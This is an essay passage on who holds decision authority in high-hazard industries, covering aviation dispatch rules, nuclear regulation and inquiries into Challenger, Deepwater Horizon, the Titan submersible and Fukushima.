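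The captain may also break normal procedures as far as safety requires. Suppose the dispatcher reports a fault that would ordinarily mean landing at the nearest airport, but the captain can see a thunderstorm over the runway. The captain may continue if that is safer than landing there. The dispatcher may know more about the fault, but the captain is better placed to weigh it against the storm and will bear the consequences of the decision.

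*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the general rule for American pilots in the Code of Federal Regulations, also makes the captain the final authority on operating the aircraft. The FAA said that the more specific airline rules take precedence where they apply. The difference matters most before take-off, when a private pilot can decide alone to set off in doubtful weather but an airline captain needs the dispatcher's agreement.

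The crash that Schein described shows that legal rules about who has the final say cannot by themselves make a captain listen. Airlines' communication training addresses this problem.

On some charter flights, the captain and the director of operations, rather than the captain and a dispatcher, are jointly responsible for starting, continuing, diverting and ending the flight. The director may delegate the work but remains responsible for it, so an airline can't have a junior employee approve flights and then blame that employee alone when one goes wrong.

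The charter rule also gives a practical reason for requiring a director of operations to have been a captain. The director may be on a call with a captain whose fuel is running down and have to judge whether the flight should continue. A manager with no flying experience could do little more than ask the captain what to do. A former captain can question the plan properly and is more likely to know when not to interfere.

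### How the law limits executives who have not run the technology

Nuclear licence conditions do not require a company's chief executive to hold an operator's licence, and the FAA sets no minimum number of years in the cockpit for an airline's chief executive. Yet executives make most of the long-term decisions about money and staff that affect safety. The law instead removes some of the choices they could get wrong, for example by setting a minimum size for reactor crews.

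The Code of Federal Regulations requires each reactor site to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, or as much as private insurers generally offer if that is less. If the estimated cost of this work is more than $100 million, the insurance money must go first towards making the reactor safe and then towards the clean-up. Executives can't use it to pay the company's other debts while the reactor is still dangerous. This restriction partly addresses Oedewald and Reiman's worry about companies in financial difficulty, but it applies only after an accident.

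The law also protects the independence of some people who check the work of others. A nuclear company can reorganise its quality-assurance staff without asking the NRC first if the staff keep enough authority and freedom to do their job, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". People who do not run the emergency preparedness programme must review every part of it at least once every two years.

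These checkers need a different kind of protection than operators do. The operator at the controls can refuse consent because of what he or she knows about the reactor at that moment. A quality-assurance inspector may know much less about the reactor's current condition, but can object to a poor weld without also having to explain a late repair to the same boss. An independent technical authority, like the US nuclear navy's, goes further, because engineers outside line management must agree before anyone waives a technical safety requirement.

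The drawback of such independence is that an engineer who never has to meet a deadline may ask for one more test every time. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion accident. Its expected benefit is only $100,000, and spending the money elsewhere might prevent more harm. The engineer's agreement is most valuable when deciding whether equipment meets a safety requirement. It is less useful for deciding how much the company should spend on safety overall, which requires comparing all the demands on the budget.

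The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps certain decisions for itself. At plants built to its newer earthquake criteria, the company must shut the reactor down after some earthquakes. Before restarting, it must demonstrate to the NRC that the earthquake did no functional damage to the features needed for safe operation. The company's staff may know the plant better than the NRC does, but they work for a company that loses money every day the reactor stays shut.

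This division suits the two decisions well. If the NRC had to approve the shutdown, the reactor might keep running while officials tried to understand the damage. Once the reactor has stopped, outsiders usually have time to examine the evidence and ask awkward questions. The company might complain about the high cost of an unnecessary week of checks, but at that stage it is much easier to correct a mistake made through caution than one made through haste.

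### Reactors that need less from their operators

The case for operational experience is weaker if a machine can stay safe without human help. Under newer American rules for commercial reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* distinguishes "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plants from "self-reliant-mitigation" plants. As the names suggest, the first kind relies on people to limit the effects of an accident, and the second is meant to do so without them.

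Plants that rely on people must have senior operators to supervise the other operators. Self-reliant plants are exempt and can instead use generally licensed reactor operators, who hold a different qualification. Even at these plants, a qualified person must approve any departure from the licence in an emergency, and a generally licensed reactor operator can do so.

However, a machine can take over another of the operator's powers. Some reactors change their output as demand for electricity rises and falls, and a person or machine must be able to block any requested change that would threaten safety. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this can be a licensed operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with suitably cautious limits. A machine can be a good choice because it reacts quickly and commercial pressure doesn't affect it. But it can block only the changes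 that its designers built it to detect as dangerous.

Safety then depends on whether the designers are right that the plant can run safely by itself. If they have missed a way it could fail, the people on shift may have less training and practice to help them notice. Operators who almost never have to step in get very little chance to learn. Engineers who want to reduce the staff at such a plant should therefore have to show more than a good record in normal running, which is what the plant handles best.

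The rules for older reactors may change too. Power Magazine reported that the NRC issued a proposal on 1 July 2026 that combined 17 reforms, including changes to quality assurance and emergency preparedness. When the NRC announced its plans, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that its regulations had not kept up with new technologies. Simpler rules could give experienced staff less paperwork and more time at the plant. But if the reforms made the people who check safety less independent, a company would depend more heavily on executives who may never have worked in a control room.

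## What did inquiries find when managers did not act on warnings from people close to the hazard?

Giving experts a say does little good if their warning never reaches the person who decides. Before each space shuttle flight, NASA asked its contractors to certify in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers reviewed the certificates, followed by the manager of the whole shuttle programme and then senior officials from headquarters. NASA followed all these steps for Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard.

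The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the officials in charge of the launch never heard about the argument.

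### What the engineers knew about cold

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Rubber hardens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

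In January 1985 NASA launched a shuttle with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch until then. Hot gas got past the first ring in both boosters and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol then tested how well a ring stayed in contact with the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F it stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

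The flight records pointed the same way, but nobody had put the figures together. The Commission later counted heat damage or leaking gas on all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was

35 ÷ 10,626 ≈ 0.3%, or about 1 in 300.

On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage. Those had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. The undamaged flights had all taken place in warm weather, so leaving them out hid the link between cold and damage.

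The engineers share some of the blame for this. Vice's *How Challenger Exploded, and Other Mistakes Were Made* describes the criticism by Edward Tufte, an expert on chart design, that the engineers' charts contained the necessary figures but arranged them so badly that nobody could see the link between temperature and ring damage. In 2002 Boisjoly and the ethicist Wade Robison replied that Tufte blamed the engineers too much, since they had been raising concerns about the rings for months. The engineers had given plenty of warning, but they had not done the simple count that might have persuaded a sceptic. Even that count would not have shown NASA what would happen at 26°F, because no shuttle had flown anywhere near that temperature.

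### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol's plant in Utah, called his colleagues together when he heard the forecast. He also telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida. McDonald asked the engineers to recommend a launch temperature and said this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one.

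After the first conference call, at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay. He was deputy manager of shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

The second call began at about 8:45 p.m., after Thiokol had faxed its charts. Boisjoly explained that cold would slow the rings down. When someone asked him to quantify the risk, he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware from earlier flights, answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for booster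 programmes, for his view, and Kilminster backed the engineers.

Mulloy did not accept their reasoning. NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint, and he objected to Thiokol setting one on the eve of a launch. He said a 53°F limit might force NASA to wait until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. So Thiokol could probably still have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

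Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised work on the rocket casings, sketched the joint on a pad and put it in front of the managers. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both men stopped when they felt that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching.

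The managers had a technical argument. In tests, a ring had sealed after engineers cut 0.125 inches out of it, and the deepest erosion in this kind of joint had been 0.053 inches. But this showed how much damage a ring could withstand, while the engineers were worried that a cold ring might not move in time to seal. Mulloy had better evidence on that point from two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though in a test device instead of a real joint.

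Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision, and Kilminster rejoined the call to recommend a launch. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. Boisjoly later told the Commission that he believed managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. McDonald, who was in Florida, kept arguing for a delay. Kilminster signed the recommendation, and McDonald later told the makers of a documentary quoted by Vice that he himself had refused to sign it.

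When Rogers asked Lund why he had changed his mind once he was told to think as a manager instead of an engineer, Lund said that the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove that they were not ready and couldn't.

A change in the burden of proof can reverse a decision even if nobody changes their estimate of the danger. Suppose managers think there is a 10% chance that the seals will fail and the crew will die. They will delay if their rule is to launch only when they are 99.9% sure that the seals will hold. They will launch if their rule is to delay only when they are 95% sure that the seals will fail. Boisjoly could not quantify the risk, so he could not have justified a delay under the second rule.

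### Who knew, and who could have stopped the launch?

The launch decision belonged to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, and above him to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. Neither they nor Gene Thomas, the launch director, knew that Thiokol had objected. After the first call, Lovingood had suggested that Reinartz alert Aldrich, and Reinartz told the Commission that he himself had decided not to. At about 11:30 that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that the booster recovery ships were struggling in rough seas, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought that the problem should be handled at his own level and that Thiokol had settled it.

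At five on the morning of the Challenger launch, managers told William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, that some people at the booster contractor Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas was outside the launch chain of command and did not pass this on.

Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known. He said this with hindsight, and another warning that morning gives some reason to doubt that telling the right people would have been enough. Rockwell, which was responsible for the orbiter, feared that ice on the launch pad might fly up and damage it. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle business, told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was not safe to launch. The Rockwell vice-president at the 9 a.m. meeting said he told NASA that the company "cannot assure that it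 is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered that Rockwell would not give an unqualified go-ahead but did not ask him to stop the launch. He continued with it because NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter.

The Commission thought Rockwell's advice was ambiguous. It found that ice did not cause the accident, but called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable. One of its members, General Donald Kutyna, said that in his experience participants in a launch conference had to answer "go" or "no-go", and could not answer "maybe". Rockwell expressed its doubts in a way that let the manager who wanted to launch decide what they meant. An airline dispatcher with the same doubts could decline to sign the release.

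Several people also relied on someone else to stop the launch. Hardy relied on Thiokol, whose managers expected their engineers to prove that the joint would fail. Aldrich relied on Marshall to tell him about anything serious. Each position was defensible alone, but together they meant that a strong objection from the people who knew the joint best had no effect.

The astronauts, who had operated the shuttle, played no part in this. John Young, the chief of NASA's astronaut office, later wrote that nobody the astronauts knew had known about the seal. The argument was between engineers and managers, as it was over the risk estimates that Feynman compared.

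### Vaughan's explanation

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It was also troubled that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. By contrast, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA had made a disastrous mistake but nobody was guilty of misconduct.

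Vaughan told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*) that NASA had an institutional habit of treating signals of danger as normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign because it has not yet led to disaster. She said that the actions she had first taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". In her view, engineers and managers had together developed, over years, a way of seeing the joint that let them carry on. According to the magazine Astronomy, most people before her book had blamed groupthink, in which a close-knit group talks itself out of its doubts.

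When a flight came back with damage, engineers reported it. They and their managers studied it, found a reason why it was tolerable, and approved the next flight. When more damage appeared, they repeated the process, comparing it with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design. If each review raised the limit on acceptable damage by 20%, no single increase would look alarming, but after ten reviews the limit would be about six times as high.

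The history of the O-rings broadly fits this description. The Commission reported that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. By 1984 analysts had calculated that erosion should never exceed 0.090 inches, and a test had shown that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing. Reviewers therefore accepted some erosion, though those figures left a margin of only about 5%.

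In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, near the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, far more than anyone had predicted. Mulloy and his colleagues decided that this ring had never sealed, and that the leak test before the flight had used too little pressure to reveal the fault. From then on they tested every nozzle joint at twice the pressure. But the test also blew holes in the putty that kept hot gas away from the rings. As NASA raised the pressure over the years, the share of flights with damage in that joint rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Mulloy agreed that the leak test could cause the damage, and said this had concerned him.

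At each stage people had tests and calculations, and a real fault in the nozzle joint to fix, so this was not plain recklessness. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had been so wrong about one joint, they should have doubted it for the other. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol itself concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

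### How well do the two explanations fit the record?

Vaughan is right that the people involved did not divide neatly into engineers and managers. Fourteen people took part in the teleconference from Thiokol's offices in Utah, and eleven of them had titles such as vice-president, director, manager or supervisor. Ebeling, a manager, raised the alarm, and Lund, the head of engineering, gave way. Hardy, who also held a senior engineering post, said that he had checked his reading of the data with several key advisers at Marshall during Thiokol's private discussion, and that none of them had disagreed. The two sides that night differed mostly in the job each person had to do, and Lund changed sides when Mason asked him to think about a different part of his job.

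Thiokol, the company that gave the warning in 1986, had spent years dismissing warnings from its customer, NASA. In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the early tests showed a significant problem. Memos signed by Ray's branch chief in 1978 and 1979 repeated the objection, and the Commission found no reply to either.

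Her claim about the rules is only partly right. The Commission agreed that NASA had followed the review procedure for Challenger, and no rule set a minimum temperature for the joint. But in July 1985, after the damage to the nozzle joint, Marshall had placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, a formal notice that someone had to deal with the problem before each flight. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell Aldrich's office about such constraints, but his office apparently never knew of this one.

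Even so, normalisation may explain the breach, because people who have stopped seeing a danger can break a reporting rule while sincerely believing that they are following it. A rule to report critical problems works only if somebody thinks a problem is critical. After the accident, Mulloy insisted that the O-rings had been a matter for his level of management and that he had needed no waiver for the cold.

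Normalisation is a less convincing explanation for the last six months, when some engineers no longer accepted the risk. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that it was a mistake to fly without fear of failure, and that a failure in the wrong joint would cost lives. Ebeling came to think Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, though he admitted that he had not told the right people. Yet in December, while a team at Thiokol was still trying to solve the problem, the company asked NASA to take it off its list of open items. Brian Russell, a member of that team, said he had drafted the request because "I was asked to do it."

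By January 1986, the paperwork showed far less concern than the engineers felt. Normalisation explains why the customer was so surprised by the objection. The factors the Commission stressed, such as the customer's anger and the reversed burden of proof, are needed to explain why managers held to the old view after their own specialists had given it up.

The two explanations overlap, since the Commission also said that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time". They differ more in what they imply for other organisations. If the main problem was that managers blocked a warning, the remedy is to make sure that warnings reach the top. But in August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring damage, and said that the backup ring in the joint that later failed might not seal. The specialists' official view, also given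 at the briefing, was that the danger was acceptable and it was safe to keep flying, and NASA did. The Commission thought headquarters had heard enough to demand a repair before the next flight. An outsider who compared the damage with the original design would have helped more than another briefing.

### An explosion on a platform where nobody objected

In some accidents, managers have no dissenting expert to overrule. In February 2015, gas alarms sounded in the pump room of the Cidade de São Mateus, a ship used as an oil and gas platform off Brazil. The platform's manager took charge, as the emergency plan required. The plan covered the first few steps, such as sending people to their assembly points, but not what to do once the crew had confirmed there was gas. The manager had come aboard that day and did not know about all the work in progress.

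He made sure the pumps were off and sent a team in to look. They found liquid dripping from a pipe joint into a pool of about two square metres. A second team went in to work out how to repair the joint. Portable detectors showed far more than enough gas for an explosion, but both teams came out unharmed. The manager let non-essential staff leave the assembly points for lunch and sent in a third team to clean up and mend the joint. The room exploded while they were hosing it down. Nine people died and twenty-six were injured.

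Investigators from Brazil's oil regulator and navy recorded no objection to the plan, even from those who went into the room. The manager had drawn on his experience of other platforms to set up a group of technical staff to advise him in emergencies, and its members went in with the emergency team. A right to stop work or a direct line to head office would probably have made little difference, because nobody seems to have wanted to use one. The crew needed a rule against entering a room full of explosive gas to do repairs, written beforehand by someone with time to think.

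Each safe return seems to have made the next trip look safer. The shuttle's safe returns had a similar effect, but over several years rather than about half an hour. The manager also had a reason to prefer a repair to an evacuation. Evacuating the ship would certainly have stopped production, and if the ship had then not exploded, his superiors might have thought him too cautious.

### How often are warnings right?

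The organisational failings behind Challenger do not seem to have been unique to it. *Achieving greater resilience to major events* (Taylor, Carhart and colleagues, 2020) reviews investigations of twelve major events in industries including chemicals, nuclear power, transport and space exploration. It groups the organisational and cultural causes under ten themes, including leadership, commercial pressure, communication, competence and outside scrutiny. It also notes that good systems on paper may not be enough where people suppress or ignore criticism.

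Accidents cannot show how often managers are wrong to overrule a warning. Suppose managers overrule their engineers 100 times and two of those decisions end in disaster. Inquiries study those two and find that the engineers were right both times. Nobody studies the other 98, or the times when managers heeded a warning and delayed unnecessarily. Someone who read only the inquiries would think that engineers who object are always right, although only 2% of the overruled warnings in this example came true.

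That would not excuse the managers, since a 2% chance of killing a crew is reason enough to wait for a warmer day. But it does mean they need a way to tell a serious warning from a routine one. How often the same people object is a useful clue. Suppose 1 launch in 100 would end in disaster and the engineers always object to that one. An objection then raises the chance of disaster from 1% to about 5% if they also object to a fifth of the safe launches, but to about 50% if they object to only one safe launch in a hundred.

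Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. If so, a recommendation against launching was unusual, which was a reason to take it seriously even though Boisjoly had no figure for the risk. Hardy and Mulloy concentrated on the weaknesses in the engineers' data. Without any expertise in rubber, they could also have asked how often Thiokol had told them not to launch.

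## What did inquiries find when experienced people made the decisions themselves?

People with more authority overruled the engineers who knew Challenger's joint best, but nobody overruled the drillers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, experienced staff there ran a critical test themselves, agreed on what the result meant and continued the job. The well blew out that evening, and eleven people died.

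### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the drilling crew. BP had hired Transocean to drill the Macondo well and kept two well site leaders, known as company men, aboard to oversee the work. The rig was about to leave, so the crew had to replace much of the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater. The mud's weight held back the oil and gas, so they first had to check that the cement at the bottom of the well would hold without it.

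They did this with a negative-pressure test. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that in the surrounding rock, then closes the well and watches the gauges. If nothing gets past the cement, the pressure stays at zero. If it climbs, oil or gas is probably coming in.

The crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud up, then closed a rubber seal around the pipe to hold back the mud above. They bled off the pressure in the drill pipe and closed the pipe, but the pressure came back. The same thing happened when they tried again. After the last attempt, the pressure climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch and stayed there.

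According to survivors, one of Transocean's senior drilling staff put this down to a "bladder effect", in which the mud above the seal pressed on the rubber, which passed the pressure on to the fluid underneath. The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe that runs to the same part of the well. They left it open for half an hour and nothing flowed. The drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi, but the company men and the crew relied on the kill line result and accepted the test as a pass.

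The explanation does not work, because both pipes led to the same space below the seal, so anything squeezing the fluid there should have raised the pressure in both. The difference in pressure suggested that something had blocked the kill line or that a valve was closed. The National Academies traced the accident to the decision to go ahead even though repeated tests had indicated that the cement was not an effective barrier.

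Even a crew that was 95% sure its cement was sound should have changed its mind after seeing the reading. If a sound well would give such a reading in one test out of 200, and a leaking well in nine out of ten, the crew should then have put the chance of a leak at about 90%.

Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a law firm's summary of one of the official inquiries, says that the company men accepted explanations that were implausible on their face. Less than a week after the blowout, one of them was still telling senior engineers, "I believe there is a bladder effect", so he probably did not knowingly approve a failed test. He had listened to someone who knew the equipment, roughly as deference to expertise recommends.

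The drillers' experience was less useful here than it looks, because most crews see few failed tests. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, the drillers needed practice with failed tests as well as successful ones. Neither the industry nor the regulator had a standard procedure for the test, and the company men accepted the result without asking engineers ashore to help interpret the readings. A rule written that morning, such as "if pressure returns on either pipe, we stop and call the office", would have taken little expertise to follow.

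BP's managers had not made clear whom to call. The company had recently reorganised, and Bartlit Beck quotes a message whose sender complained that engineering leadership was "driving chaos" and asked, "What is my authority?" The chief counsel's team thought the reorganisation had affected decisions in the weeks before the blowout, when BP and its contractors took nearly all the steps that made a blowout more likely.

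### Four visitors who knew drilling

Four senior managers were touring the rig that day. Hopkins says in *Management walks arounds* that they arrived by helicopter about seven hours before the blowout, and that during those hours there were several signs that oil and gas were forcing their way up the well. According to Quality Digest, all four had worked on rigs and knew drilling in detail. The crew told them there was some trouble with the test but it "was no big deal", and the managers did not ask how the crew was solving the problem or monitoring the flow.

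In the journal version of the paper, *Management walk-arounds*, Hopkins argues that executives on such visits too often take safety to mean preventing slips, trips and falls, and overlook the hazards that can destroy the rig. The visitors had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. BP's Texas City refinery had exploded five years earlier, so the company knew that a site with few injuries could still have a major accident.

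Quality Digest may be too hopeful in saying that the right question from the visitors could have averted the disaster. A visitor who asked how the test had gone would have heard that it had gone well. He would have needed to ask what both gauges read and why they differed. The visitors' experience was worth having aboard because a former driller could think of that question, while a career accountant probably could not. But they were guests, and they had no task that required them to use that experience. Roberts's management by exception has the same weakness if senior people rely on the crew to tell them whether anything is going wrong.

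Authority on the rig was also unclear once the emergency began. Transocean's offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the captain was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency. The Coast Guard's inquiry found that command did not pass at once to the captain after the explosions, and that he asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well. The disconnection system failed when a crew member tried it, so the confusion may have made no difference. Still, the rig had no rehearsed handover between the two experienced people in command, and La Porte and Consolini's emergency pattern depends on one.

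### The Titan submersible

OceanGate's submersible Titan took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,880 metres down. Its pressure hull, the part that kept the sea out, was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard. The pilot was Stockton Rush, OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive.

Rush knew the vessel first-hand. In December 2018 he took an earlier Titan hull down to 3,939 metres alone. He repeatedly risked his life on his own judgement, but remained overconfident despite the danger.

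His formal qualifications were weaker. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) says that he got his master's licence after OceanGate falsely gave the Titan's tonnage as 26, which the Coast Guard informally estimated at 4. Investigators found no evidence that OceanGate had formally documented him as a pilot, or that he had completed a Titan-specific training programme.

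OceanGate's own safety manual required a director of safety, but the investigators could not identify one, and several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer by default. Each dive's mission director was supposed to have the power to cancel it if conditions became unsafe. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, a commentary that reprints parts of the Coast Guard's report, describes two incidents that show how this worked in practice. In May 2021 another pilot reported a fault in the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air and asked to surface. Rush at first refused, and agreed only after the director of engineering intervened. Two months later Rush was aboard when the motors for dropping ballast failed. The mission director repeatedly told him to jettison the whole weight tray. Rush refused because there was no spare, and proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until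 the emergency weights came loose by themselves. The crew eventually dropped the weights without losing the tray.

Rush overruled the person in the submersible in the first case and the person in charge of the dive in the second. He made the decision wherever he was, so the company's formal division of authority had no practical effect.

### The people who objected to Rush

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had long experience with submersibles. In January 2018 he reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (layers coming apart, and small holes) in pieces cut from the ends of the first hull. Rush met him on 19 January and said that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that Lochridge's experience had led him to views "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". The company dismissed Lochridge four days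 later.

Rush argued at the meeting that not everybody at Boeing gets to sign off on the aerodynamics. That was a fair point, because a company would probably never build anything if every specialist could veto every design. But somebody at Boeing does sign off, and outside regulators check the result. Lochridge had repeatedly asked to see documents showing that the structure was sound, and no outside body had certified it.

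Lochridge then complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. OceanGate sued him for sharing confidential information. The regulator's investigator had a large backlog and never started on the case, and Lochridge withdrew his complaint that December. An email that might have alerted the Coast Guard apparently never arrived.

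Aerossurance says the implosion proved Lochridge right, which is a fair assessment of his broader complaint that OceanGate had not tested the vessel properly. But he had inspected the first hull, and the one that imploded was a later hull that OceanGate built after he left.

Other experienced people agreed with him. In 2018 more than twenty submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's established practices. In April 2019 the owner of another submersible heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull during a deep test dive. He wrote to Rush that the hull might have a worsening flaw, and asked how many more dives Rush planned and what his go/no-go criteria were. Rush answered that he wanted up to five more dives to gather data, but named no result that would make him stop. The next month a pilot shone a torch behind the hull's lining and found a crack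 more than a metre long.

The director of engineering had by then refused to approve that summer's expedition to the Titanic, and OceanGate dismissed him soon after the pilot found the crack. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) adds that he would not dive in the vessel he had designed because he did not trust the operations crew. Lochridge, who ran operations, said that the engineers had ignored him. The quarrel resembles the conflict between operators and engineers that Schein described, but at OceanGate neither side could win without Rush's support.

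### What the dives taught OceanGate

After many safe dives, a crew can come to believe that a hull is strong, even while the dives are weakening it. OceanGate encouraged this mistake by counting the first hull's 49 dives in the second hull's total. The second hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it began carrying customers to the Titanic.

On 15 July 2022, as the Titan neared the surface at the end of Dive 80, the people aboard heard a loud bang. A contractor raised it with one of OceanGate's directors, who told her she did not have "an explorer mindset". The company sent her home before her contract ended.

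The Titan carried sensors that measured how much the hull deformed under pressure. OceanGate plotted their readings against time. When the NTSB plotted them against depth, a standard method, it found that the hull had responded differently at shallow depths after Dive 80. The investigators concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated at the end of that dive and that OceanGate should have taken the Titan out of service at once. The Titan imploded on Dive 88. As with Challenger's O-rings, people had recorded the relevant data but had not arranged it in a way that showed the danger. More piloting experience would not have helped Rush interpret the data, but an engineer with the authority to cancel the next dive might have.

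Some people at OceanGate did not think the company was careless. The operations manager told the NTSB that safety was something Rush "preached a lot", and staff on the last expedition named the small boats that carried people to and from the launch platform as the biggest hazard. They may well have been sincere, since a small boat in an Atlantic swell looks more dangerous than a smooth white hull. The executives Hopkins described had similarly focused on the visible hazards on the Deepwater Horizon.

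The Coast Guard thinks a director of safety could have greatly reduced the risk. That is less certain, because someone Rush could dismiss would have been in the same position as Lochridge. The board of directors could have protected such a person, but the investigators found that it mostly lent the company credibility. One member, a retired Coast Guard admiral, said he had no background in marine safety when he joined.

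### Captains at the controls

Airlines had already faced a milder form of this problem. In 1994 the NTSB published a study of 37 major accidents to American airliners between 1978 and 1990 that the crew's actions had contributed to. The captain had been flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers usually take turns flying.

If captains flew exactly half of all flights, the chance that they would be flying in at least 30 of 37 accidents would be about 1 in 10,000. The difference may be partly because captains take the controls in bad weather or on difficult approaches. But the study also found failures to monitor or challenge a mistake in 31 of the 37 accidents, which suggests a simpler reason, that a captain's mistakes are harder to correct. A first officer has to correct the boss, whereas a captain watching a first officer has more experience and can take over.

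Where there is a choice, it may therefore be safer for the senior person to watch while the junior one works the controls. Rush instead piloted the Titan himself, and the mission director who was supposed to monitor him also worked for him.

Airlines had begun crew training well before 1994, after crashes such as the one at Portland. The NTSB now wanted new first officers to practise monitoring and challenging, and captains to practise both giving and receiving challenges. Airlines later replaced the term "the pilot not flying" with "the pilot monitoring", which describes the second pilot's job. Accident rates have fallen since, but aircraft have also improved so much in other ways that it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to the training.

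### One engineer in two posts at Fukushima

Masao Yoshida managed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan when an earthquake and tsunami cut off its power on 11 March 2011. By the next evening his staff were using fire engines to pump seawater into the first reactor. A senior executive of TEPCO, the company that owned the plant, telephoned from the prime minister's office and told him to stop, because the government had not yet agreed to it. Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to carry on whatever he heard next, then announced over the video link to head office that the pumping would stop.

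His disobedience made him a hero to many people in Japan, and it fits the argument for letting operators decide. He knew the reactor needed water immediately, while the people instructing him were thinking about approval. TEPCO later found that some of the water had gone into other pipes instead of reaching the reactor, but stopping could only have made things worse.

Three years earlier, however, Yoshida had run the head-office department responsible for the company's nuclear equipment. In 2008 a calculation there suggested that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, close to the height of about 15 metres that the 2011 tsunami reached. The main buildings of the first four reactors stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO did not act on the figure and instead asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method further, which would take years. The Japanese government's investigators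 reported that Yoshida and his superior, Sakae Muto, had both doubted that such a wave would come.

Yoshida had years of experience in nuclear power in both posts, so inexperience cannot explain the difference. The change of job may explain some of it, because at head office he had an uncertain calculation, a large bill and no immediate danger, while at the plant he had an overheating reactor and several hundred people nearby. But the type of decision also changed. His career had taught him what a reactor would do without cooling, but the head-office decision depended on how often a fifteen-metre wave reaches that coast, which he could not have learned from any career.

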